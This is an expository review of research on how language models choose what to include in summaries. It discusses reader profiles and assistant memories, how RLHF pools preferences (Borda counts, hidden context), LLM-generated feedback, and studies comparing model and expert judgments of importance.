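They recruited 20 volunteers through professional networks, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates. Each volunteer described their expertise, their research area and how they would use the summaries, then typed a question from their own work. The system retrieved ten scientific abstracts that matched the question. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, each summarised the abstracts twice, once with the volunteer's profile and once without it. The volunteer compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament, with two first-round pairs and a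 final, without knowing which summary was which. If neither summary in a pair was good enough, the volunteer could say so.

The volunteers completed 140 of these sessions, and 125 finals produced a winner. Personalised summaries won 79 of those finals, or 63.2%, but this figure seems to include finals between two personalised summaries, where a personalised summary was bound to win. When Cachola and colleagues excluded pairs in which both summaries were of the same kind, the personalised summary won 58.5% of the remaining 248 comparisons from both rounds.

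The simplest test of a profile is to compare two summaries by the same model, one personalised and one not. In the first round, the personalised version won 51 of 89 comparisons (57.3%), which was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.239). The profile may still have had an effect, because with so few comparisons the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. That interval treats the comparisons as independent, although each volunteer made several.

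Cachola and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 248 comparisons, adjusting for the models involved and the round. For DeepSeek, the stronger model, the odds ratio in favour of the personalised summary was 1.86, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 3.42. This means DeepSeek's personalised summary would beat its generic one about 65% of the time, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. By the same estimates, Llama's personalised summary would beat its generic one about 58% of the time.

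So the profile probably helped, at least with DeepSeek, but the choice of model seems to have mattered more. In the direct first-round contests between the two models, DeepSeek won 68 of the 93 decisions that Cachola and colleagues report (73%). This suggests that readers weren't dissatisfied only because the model knew too little about them, since a stronger model did much better with the same information.

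The design may have understated how much a profile can help. Every volunteer had typed a specific question, so even the generic summaries reflected much of what they wanted. A profile might add more when a reader asks only for the top three insights.

However, we can't be sure that volunteers preferred the personalised summaries because of the findings they included. A volunteer might prefer a summary because it assumed the right amount of background knowledge or used familiar terms. The sources were ten short abstracts, so we also can't infer much from the experiment about what a model would drop from a 200-page report. It therefore supports the view only modestly.

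A profile can also go out of date. The volunteers' profiles included how they meant to use the summaries, and a reader's purpose can change from one request to the next.

### Assistants that remember their users

Chatbots can now build such a profile without a form, by extracting facts and preferences from past conversations and storing them as memories. According to *PersistBench* (2026), leaked instructions suggest that assistants usually load a fixed set of these memories at the start of every conversation, whatever its topic.

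This can go wrong if the memories don't suit the request. Suppose the engineer once helped the finance officer with a loan application, and the assistant now treats the engineer as someone who works in finance. It gives her A, B and D, which is worth 13 points to her, four fewer than the bland summary. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that chatbots with memory retrieved memories even when they were completely irrelevant, and then gave them too much weight. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, also found that irrelevant memories interfered with models' understanding of what the user meant. They had the model reason about whether a memory was relevant to the request before using it, which fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant.

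The most direct recent evidence on what users prefer comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people chose between pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories and one without any.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
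|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use personal details whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also differed by model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%), but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory (59.5% to 30.7%).

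This is hard to reconcile with the view that models lack information rather than skill. A model that was ideal at choosing what to use would ignore any memory that didn't help, so having memories would never make its answers worse on average. In these comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more information about its users when it had memory, but they liked its answers less. Even with the two models that did better with memory, there were many cases where people preferred the answer written without it.

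These percentages don't describe typical use, however, because another model selected, for each person, the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the memories had changed the answer most. The questions came from everyday ChatGPT use, not from requests to summarise long documents. When people strongly preferred one answer, the two best predictors that they would choose the one with memory were more headings and greater length. The relevance of the memories came third.

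Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs (68%). The figure was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. Even a complete profile could not have predicted all of these choices.

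## The view that training on pooled judgments produces an average reader

When a model has no information about its reader, its training largely determines which three findings it chooses. That training usually includes many people's pooled comparisons of outputs. Critics argue that this teaches the model to please an average reader who may not exist.

### Learning from comparisons

Summarising was one of the first tasks on which this kind of training clearly worked. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started with a model trained to imitate the summaries people wrote for their own posts.

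They then collected pairs of summaries of the same post and asked hired labellers which was better. They trained a reward model on these judgments to score summaries of a given post. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error, to make the summariser write higher-scoring summaries. People preferred the resulting summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, even with a fairly small model. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

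The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here r(a) is the score of summary a. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring summary 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, and the formula has no term for who was choosing.

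The summariser doesn't simply maximise the score, because it could drift into odd text that the reward model misjudges. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When they pushed an earlier version too hard towards high scores, labellers liked its summaries less.

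### The reader in the labellers' instructions

The labellers' instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. "Purpose" meant the purpose of the original post, such as asking for advice. The researchers judged quality by how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to an imagined reader who couldn't read the original, but they didn't give that reader a job or a decision to make.

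Stiennon and colleagues kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, gave them regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest performers. The labellers were therefore not a cross-section of readers, and their comparisons mostly recorded many people's attempts to apply one standard. The researchers write that "deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward" and raise concerns about disagreement only for more complex tasks. Spärck Jones would probably have disagreed, since she thought nobody could judge a summary without knowing its purpose.

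Even with this training, people often disagreed. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons they shared, though most comparisons went to only one labeller. Using the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

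Mistakes alone could produce these figures. If everyone independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. But the figures would be the same if 17% of people wanted the other summary in each pair. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they discussed, so at least among people with a shared standard, much of the disagreement probably didn't reflect real differences in what they wanted.

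### How pooling ranks outputs

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when people want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, which can include the person's identity, purpose and mood.

In their invented example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

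Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks outputs by their Borda count. In this setting, an output's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other outputs, with a tie counting as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Apart from a small technical adjustment, it runs as follows:

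1. The scores predict how many comparisons each output should win. If an output wins more than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, so training settles only when every output's predicted total matches its actual total.
2. Suppose output a has a score no higher than output b's. Then a's predicted chance against any rival is no better than b's, and its predicted total can't be higher either.
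3. So if a actually wins more often than b, it must have the higher score. Ranking by score and ranking by Borda count therefore give the same order.

Suppose the finance officer, the engineer and the lawyer each contribute the same number of comparisons of four summaries: the bland one and three others, each best for one of them.

| Summary | Finance officer | Engineer | Lawyer | Wins out of 9 |
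|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 16 | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| A, B, D | 21 | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| A, B, E | 12 | 22 | 14 | 3.5 |
| A, C, F | 13 | 13 | 22 | 4.5 |

The bland summary is nobody's first choice, but it beats each of the others by two readers to one because it is everyone's second choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests a similar effect in chatbots, which may feel like "the safe average" because of how training on pooled judgments counts comparisons, and not only because developers trained them to be cautious.

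But pooling doesn't always favour the blandest option. If the three readers compared all 20 possible sets of three findings, the set A, B and F would come first with 34.5 wins out of 57, against 33.5 for the bland summary, even though two of the three readers prefer the bland summary to A, B and F. So developers partly determine what a pooled reward model favours when they choose which outputs people compare.

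The rule can also overrule a majority and reward people for misreporting their preferences. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets seven wins, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though three of the five people prefer blue. If two of blue's supporters falsely ranked red last, blue would win six to five.

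### Mild preferences and urgent needs

A comparison records which summary someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose summary X covers general growth and summary Y covers a loan breach:

| Summary | 60% of readers | 40% of readers | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Y | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |

If everyone consistently chooses the summary they value more, X wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores X higher than Y by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, although Y is worth far more on average.

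Giving each reader their preferred summary would yield an average of 6.6, so choosing X for everyone loses 3.2 points. Only 0.6 of that loss comes from having to use the same summary for everyone, because Y alone would have averaged 6.0. The other 2.6 points are lost because the comparisons didn't measure how badly the minority needed Y.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority into near unanimity. With the penalty described above, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by e^(lead/β). Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main experiments. If the starting model were equally likely to write X or Y, a lead of ln(1.5) would make the trained model about 3,300 times more likely to write X than Y. Real training stops short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction. At a β of 1, the model would write X 60% of the time, matching the share of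 readers who prefer it.

Inconsistent choices can help. Suppose each reader follows the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own values as the scores. The 60% have only a mild preference for X and pick it 73% of the time, while the 40% almost always pick Y. Y then wins about 56% of comparisons, so the reward model scores Y higher. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when people choose in this noisy way, there is a limit to how far the Borda winner's average value can fall below the best available. The guarantee weakens as choices become more consistent, and without noise there is no limit.

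We can't fix the problem for consistent choosers just by analysing the comparisons differently. Suppose the 40% valued Y at 2 instead of 9. They would make the same choices, but X would have the higher mean, 3.4 against 3.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average value from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. Numerical ratings could distinguish the two cases, though people may exaggerate or use the scale differently from one another.

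Pooling does less harm when readers' values vary around the average in the same random way for every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the ranking then matches average value. But a loan breach is worth 10 to one reader and 1 to another, while general growth is worth 6 to all three readers. When the variation differs between outputs like this, the ranking can be wrong.

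### Choosing how to pool

Average value isn't a neutral standard either. In the six-finding example, the summary made of everyone's favourites (D, E and F) averages 14 points, against 16.7 for the bland one (A, B and C). If missing the loan breach would be a disaster for the finance officer, we might still prefer D, E and F. Someone who cares more about total usefulness would choose A, B and C. Either choice depends on how we weigh readers' interests, and more data wouldn't settle that.

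*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats several such rules as pursuing different aims over the same set of possible outcomes. One aim is to make the rule strategyproof, so that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. The paper's main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and gives everyone that person's choice. It would choose X over Y 60% of the time, for an average value of about 4.4. A rule that protects the worst-off group would choose Y, which gives that group 4 points instead of 1.

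Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A reward model that gave more weight to urgent needs would help the finance officer, but it would also give more influence to anyone who strongly wanted something harmful or trivial included.

### Does training flatten summaries?

The mathematics shows what pooling would do under certain assumptions, but not how much it contributes to the summaries people get. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, measured one possible effect, the loss of emotional tone. They trained two small open models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and used a separate program to score the sentiment of the summaries. They report that the scores varied 30 to 40% less after preference training than before. Three people who examined 50 pairs of summaries also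 found the ones produced after preference training more neutral.

Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that when a reward model combines different people's tastes, neutral wording survives because it offends the fewest people. However, they didn't compare pooled training with training on one person's choices, so the loss of emotion might have nothing to do with pooling.

The loss of variety in sentiment may be real, but their explanation of it is doubtful. They mainly blame the penalty on moving away from the starting model, and attribute 82% of the suppression of emotional words to it. That figure appears to be the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative, since the positive and negative shares for each part of the training add up to 100%. The starting model also produced the most varied sentiment, so a stronger pull towards it should have preserved variety, but variance fell from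 0.184 with the weakest penalty to 0.073 with the strongest.

Preference training doesn't always remove emotion. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, someone asks for advice about a first date. The model trained on comparisons mentions that the poster is "a bit nervous and excited", while the model trained only to imitate leaves this out. This is only one example, but the training made this summary more personal.

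A pooled model may also do minorities little harm if they find its choice acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge chatbot answers to 107 questions. Each question had three answers, and three participants accepted or rejected each one. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers won majority approval. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers that are valid from another cultural or practical viewpoint.

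The 79% is weak evidence for such viewpoints because participants accepted 65% of the answers, and independent random judgments at that rate would give two or more approved answers for about 80% of the questions. The high acceptance rate does suggest that many forced choices are between two answers a person would find acceptable, but a reader would not find a summary acceptable if it omitted the one finding they have to act on.

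### Personal and group reward models

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop treating disagreement as noise. She says that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, pooled training favours directness and fails the minority. Someone in the minority on several such preferences gets a model that doesn't suit them on any of them. She adds that satisfied users may not know how much better a personal model could be, because they have nothing to compare their current one with.

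She makes two predictions. In the 60/40 example the majority gets its way, but she also describes pooled training as serving an average user who represents nobody. Both can happen, depending on the options. With only two, the larger group wins, but if a compromise that most people rank second is added, it can win.

Gârbacea would let models adapt style, tone and emphasis to each user, but keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. Choosing findings for a summary can involve both emphasis and safety. The finance officer could reasonably get a summary that leaves out the contract clause, but if the failed pump test endangered people, every reader should probably be told about it.

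Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. One group of 20 raters preferred concise answers, another detailed ones and another technical ones. A single reward model trained on their pooled judgments predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. Sorting the raters into three clusters and training a reward model for each raised accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

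The improvement is large partly because the pooled model did so badly on a task where random guessing would have been right half the time. Gopinadh and colleagues describe one group as the majority and two as minorities, although all three had 20 members, so the result doesn't show a majority outvoting anyone. The groups differed mainly in the length and style of the answers they liked, and nobody trained a chatbot or summariser with the reward models. The experiment shows that separating people with opposing tastes can help a simple model predict their choices, but it provides little evidence about real readers.

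Stiennon and colleagues' data offer a more realistic test because they record who made each comparison. According to *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025), 76 annotators rated the 64,832 pairs. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) used the five most active annotators to test reward models for individuals and for clusters. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) also used clusters, assigning each annotator to the one whose reward model best explained their choices.

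Another approach describes each person as a mixture of a few typical users. *PAL* (2024) did this with a very small model and predicted choices between the Reddit summaries about as well as an earlier method. For someone new, it used a weighted average of the typical users, so a person who has not yet made any comparisons still gets an average reader's reward model.

These data probably understate how much readers differ, because the researchers had trained the annotators to apply a common standard and kept those who did so reasonably well. The annotators also weren't choosing summaries for their own work. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) avoided this problem by simulating conflicting preferences for the 40 most active annotators, with 26 in the majority and 14 in the minority. This tests the training method more clearly, but it doesn't use the annotators'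 real preferences.

*PREFER* (2026) comes closer to testing which facts a summary should include. Its system learned how much each of ten users cared about different aspects of beauty products, then chose sentences from product reviews to match. On 50 new products, its choices fit a user's interests better than choices based on one averaged profile in 76.6% of 2,500 evaluations. But the users' feedback came from a controlled model, and each profile took 100 rounds of feedback to learn. The result shows that personal preferences can improve content selection when they are stable and the system can learn them, which is harder to guarantee with real people.

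### Too little data, too much information

A personal reward model needs many comparisons from the same person. In the Reddit data, the average annotator rated about 850 pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If the same trend held for smaller amounts, a reward model trained on one annotator's 850 comparisons would be about seven points less accurate than the pooled model because of the smaller dataset. To match the pooled model, it would have to gain those seven points by fitting that person's tastes.

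Researchers can reduce the number of comparisons needed from each person by starting from a shared model and learning only how that person's preferences differ from it. But most users have provided no comparisons at all, and the finance officer is unlikely to rate hundreds of summaries before asking for one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare its method with personal reward models on only one family of tasks, because users in the others had a history but no labelled preferences.

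The data could also reveal more than people expect. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer someone's politics, health or finances from seemingly harmless preferences. An outsider who saw a record of the finance officer's sudden interest in breached loan conditions could guess that her company was in trouble. Federated learning partly addresses this by keeping each person's data on their own device and sharing only changes to the model. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tested a version on the Reddit comparisons, treating each annotator as a separate device.

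A pooled model might be enough if it had a good description of the reader. The Borda result concerns information the reward model doesn't receive. If each comparison came with a profile saying which group the reader belonged to, one reward model could learn to prefer X for the 60% and Y for the 40%, for an average of 6.6 points. Developers would still need comparisons from people with different jobs and purposes, but wouldn't need a separate model for each person. Anything the profile left out would still be hidden context.

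Some evidence suggests that profiles can also work without new training. Li and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization*, had a model analyse how one user's preferences differed from other users', then used that analysis to guide summaries of reviews and news. This method beat strong alternatives on an automated test of whether each summary could be matched to the right user. However, a summary that can be matched to a user isn't necessarily the one that user would choose. In Tsaknakis and colleagues' tests, models also usually met simulated users' hidden preferences once they had learned what those preferences were. So pooled training may explain why a model's default summary is bland, but models can still write for a particular person.

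Even without profiles, a reward model could estimate how much people disagree about an output. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of values for each chatbot answer instead of a single score. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated value when everyone judged helpfulness, and 77% when everyone judged harmlessness. When the data mixed the two kinds of judgment without labelling them, the figure fell to 53%. A summariser could use the same method to detect that readers disagree sharply about the loan breach, and then ask who is reading.

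### Feedback from models

Developers can also have a language model judge summaries in place of people, since detailed human feedback is expensive. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, cite a project that spent more than $30,000 on 2,025 summaries. They instead had Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, judge about 125,000 summaries. In the most detailed version of this feedback, the model checked individual sentences and key facts to score faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human scores, compared with 0.47 when the same model gave a single overall mark. A small model trained on the detailed feedback outperformed one nearly ten times its size on those three qualities.

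This avoids pooling different people's choices, but it doesn't take any particular reader into account. Suppose the judge's list of key facts for the six-finding report is A, B and C, and each summary has one sentence per finding. The bland summary, which covers A, B and C, scores 100% for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The finance officer's best summary covers A, B and D. It scores 100% for faithfulness but 67% for both completeness and conciseness, because D isn't on the list, so it averages 78%. Song and colleagues treated a summary as a good example if it averaged at least 80%, and as a bad one if it scored at least 20 points less than the good one. By that rule, the officer's summary would be a bad example beside the bland one, and the summariser would learn to avoid the summary the officer needs.

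## The view that models have their own ranking of importance

A third explanation is that models drop different kinds of information in much the same order, whoever the reader is. The loan breach would then be missing because models tend to drop that kind of information early.

This view makes a different prediction from the previous two. If a model only lacked information about its reader, or had learned to please an average one, its default summaries should still include anything that nearly every reader wants. A model with its own ranking might leave such things out. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where readers agree on what they want and the models' summaries don't match it.

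### Which questions a shorter summary still answers

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, looked for such a ranking in 13 models, the newest from 2024. They asked each model to summarise the same documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model with less space would drop the least important information first. The documents were 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, the discussion sections of 106 astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts.

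The analysis had three steps:

1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that they typically answered, such as what treatment a trial had tested. The researchers merged questions with the same meaning, which left between 10 and 21 for each kind of text.
2. A second model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims.
3. A third model checked which of those claims each summary supported.

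A summary's score on a question is the share of claims in the full answer that the summary supports. Suppose the question is whether the company is keeping to its loan agreement, and the full answer has four claims: the loan requires a minimum amount of cash, the company fell below it in June, the bank may demand repayment, and talks have begun. A 200-word summary that supports three of them scores 0.75, a 50-word summary that mentions only the shortfall scores 0.25, and a 10-word summary about growth scores 0. Averaging each question's scores over all the documents shows which questions the summaries still answer as they get shorter.

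For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries tended to cover the study's focus and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently, so the order didn't simply follow how common each kind of information was.

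### How stable the ranking is

Each model summarised every document five times at each length. The rankings of the questions had an average correlation of 0.98 between runs, but a baseline that chose its content at random scored 0.92, so the high correlation is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems. Averages over a hundred or so documents hardly change between runs, and some questions will rank high under almost any procedure, probably because their answers recur throughout a document.

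A stricter test is whether two summaries of the same document by the same model include the same claims. On this test, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.80 for the clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Since alpha corrects for chance, this is better evidence that the models select claims consistently, although a setting that limited randomness contributed to the agreement.

Different models also had broadly compatible rankings. Models from the same family didn't reliably agree with each other more than models from different families did, and the newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini. Similar source texts or training on pooled judgments might explain this, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

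Consistency alone doesn't support the view, however. Trienes and colleagues told the models nothing about a reader, and even an ideal summarizer given the same request five times would pick the same findings each time. To test the view, we need to know whether the models' choices differ from what people want.

### The missing statistics

To find out, the researchers recruited 18 experts: three physicians for the clinical trials and five people for each of the other kinds of text. The experts and the models both rated how important it was for a summary to answer each question, from 1 to 5. A few of the results appear below, with the scores for the models' summaries converted to the same scale.

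| Question | Models' summaries | Models' ratings | Experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: comparison between groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: broader context | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

All three physicians gave statistical results the highest rating, but the models tended to drop them early. The summaries usually kept the study's implications, which one physician thought readers should work out for themselves. Lack of information about the reader doesn't easily explain why the models dropped the statistics, since a model that guessed it was writing for a physician would have had good reason to include them.

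The scoring method probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose the full answer about a trial's statistics contains ten claims, and a summary includes only the two that show whether the treatment worked. The summary scores 0.2, though a physician might be satisfied with it. A summary can easily score 1 on a question with a one-claim answer, such as which condition the trial treated. The high score for the main outcome suggests that the summaries usually reported what happened but left out many of the figures behind it.

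### How well any model could match the experts

Across all the questions, the experts' ratings correlated only weakly with what the summaries included (0.24 on average) and with the models' own ratings (0.32). But the experts also disagreed with each other. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for clinical trials, 0.26 for related-work sections and only 0.16 for astrophysics. When asked about a study's challenges and limitations, the five astrophysicists gave ratings of 1, 1, 5, 2 and 4, so no single ranking could have matched them all.

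We can roughly estimate how well a model could have done. If the experts share one underlying ranking and each expert's ratings contain independent noise, then two experts who correlate at r each correlate with the shared ranking at √r. A model that learned the shared ranking perfectly would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.40 for astrophysics. The table compares these ceilings with the random baseline and the results for GPT-4o-mini, which has a complete set of figures.

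| Text | Experts with each other | Rough ceiling | GPT-4o-mini's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's summaries | Random summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

When GPT-4o-mini rated importance directly, its ratings agreed with the experts' at least as well as the experts' ratings agreed with each other for every kind of text. For astrophysics, its agreement with the experts exceeded the ceiling, which can happen by chance with only 13 questions and five experts.

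Its summaries matched the experts less well. For meetings they did nearly as well as another expert, but for clinical trials they reached only half the ceiling and barely beat the random baseline. For related-work sections they did worse than the random baseline. The experts' disagreement therefore explains much, but not all, of the low average.

The average for meetings, only 0.31, is a little misleading. The four models with individual results scored between 0.51 and 0.59, so the average must include other systems that did much worse. On the other hand, these comparisons used the 200-word summaries because those matched the experts best overall. A list of three insights is usually much shorter, and shorter summaries matched the experts less well for meetings and related-work sections.

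### Ratings are not summaries

The experts rated how important each type of question is to "a typical reader" in their field. They saw an example answer to each question but did not judge a summary of a paper they needed to read. A physician might rate statistics as essential in general but not mind their absence from a summary of a trial whose result is obvious.

The experts also didn't write any summaries. Trienes and colleagues concede that people's ratings may not reflect how they summarise. Physicians who rate statistics at 5 may still cut them from a 50-word summary. If so, comparing models' summaries with experts' ratings would make models look less like people than they are.

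Other researchers have tried to measure importance from what people do. *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026) measures it from five summaries of each text, though the paper says it assumes, without proving, that summaries are the right standard. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) notes that the obvious alternative of having people mark the important sentences gives unstable results. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares human and model summaries of novels by matching the sentences in both to the chapters they draw on.

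### What models call important and what they include

The models' ratings were also poor predictors of what their own summaries included. The average correlation was 0.33, and the highest, for GPT-4o-mini, was only 0.56. If the finance officer asks a model whether a breached loan condition is important, it will probably answer yes, but its summary may still leave it out.

Part of the gap comes from unstable ratings, because ratings that change a lot between runs can't closely match the model's own summaries. When the researchers shuffled the questions and asked again, the average correlation between runs was only 0.45, though it was 0.76 for GPT-4o.

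The two prompts also differed in that only the rating prompt described the reader. It told the model to imagine that it was summarising for a typical reader in the field, who would see only the summary. The summarising prompt just asked for a summary of up to a certain number of words. A simple control would be to add the same description of the reader to the summarising prompt. If the statistics then appeared in the shorter summaries, their omission would be at least partly due to the original prompt.

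Length may also affect what a model includes. Statistical results take many words to report, while a study's implications can be stated in one short sentence. A model could rate the statistics higher and still leave them out because they would take up too much of a 50-word summary. The problem would then be how it fits information into the space.

### Writing and judging

In *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between the summaries that models write and the ones they choose. Their method, PROFILE, compares the qualities that people favour in a text with those that models favour. For summaries, they used ten qualities, including length, number of facts, fluency and whether the summary keeps the intent of the original. The human judgments came from the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

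To measure what a model favours when it writes, they asked it for summaries of the same post that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. They then compared the summaries in pairs and calculated a score for each quality:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs in which the summary with the higher target score has more of the quality, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. For GPT-4o, length scored 0.978, so the summary it wrote for the higher score was almost always the longer one. For people, keeping the intent of the post scored highest, at about 0.60. People also tended to dislike words that weren't in the original, whereas GPT-4o used more of them in the summaries it wrote for high scores.

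In one example, a Reddit user had found an unpaid $500 gas bill from a house they lived in at college. GPT-4o's top-scoring summary had 93 words and mentioned that the user was new to Reddit and had moved back to the Midwest. People preferred a 61-word version, written for a score of 3, that went straight to the bill.

Oh and colleagues then ranked the ten qualities by their scores and compared the rankings. On a scale from -1 to 1, GPT-4o's agreement with people was only 0.16 when it wrote summaries and 0.82 when it chose the better of two existing summaries. Of the 45 pairs of qualities, GPT-4o's ranking put about 26 in the same order as people when it wrote, and about 41 when it judged.

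This comparison favours judging. GPT-4o judged the same pairs as people did, so whenever it picked the same winner, it automatically favoured the same qualities. It wrote its own summaries separately, and they could be much longer than the ones people had compared. Asking a model for a poor summary may also just lead it to write a short one, though Oh and colleagues found that summaries written for a score of 5 closely resembled the model's ordinary ones, which makes this less of a worry.

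The paper's first version, *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), also tested reward models. Their priorities were closer to people's than those of the language models trained with them, so errors in the reward models probably don't fully explain why the summaries differ from what people prefer.

The researchers also tried to use a model's judgments to improve its writing. GPT-4o compared two of its own drafts of each summary, explained which was better, and used that feedback to write a new version. The changes agreed with people's priorities at 0.45, compared with -0.07 and -0.29 for two kinds of revision without feedback. The researchers also report success from retraining a smaller model on its own judgments, but its agreement rose only from 0.111 to 0.156, which is equivalent to putting one more pair of the ten qualities in the right order.

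PROFILE measures general qualities of a summary, not which findings it includes, so a model could learn to write shorter, more relevant summaries and still leave out the loan breach. But the feedback result suggests that the model's writing habits aren't fixed, since having it judge its own drafts changed them.

### People still write better summaries

The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) compared human summaries with those of five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws. For each of 1,820 samples, three judges ranked the human summary and the five model summaries without knowing who had written them.

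The human summaries beat each model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, although judges found GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries more coherent. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the human summaries were shorter relative to the source.

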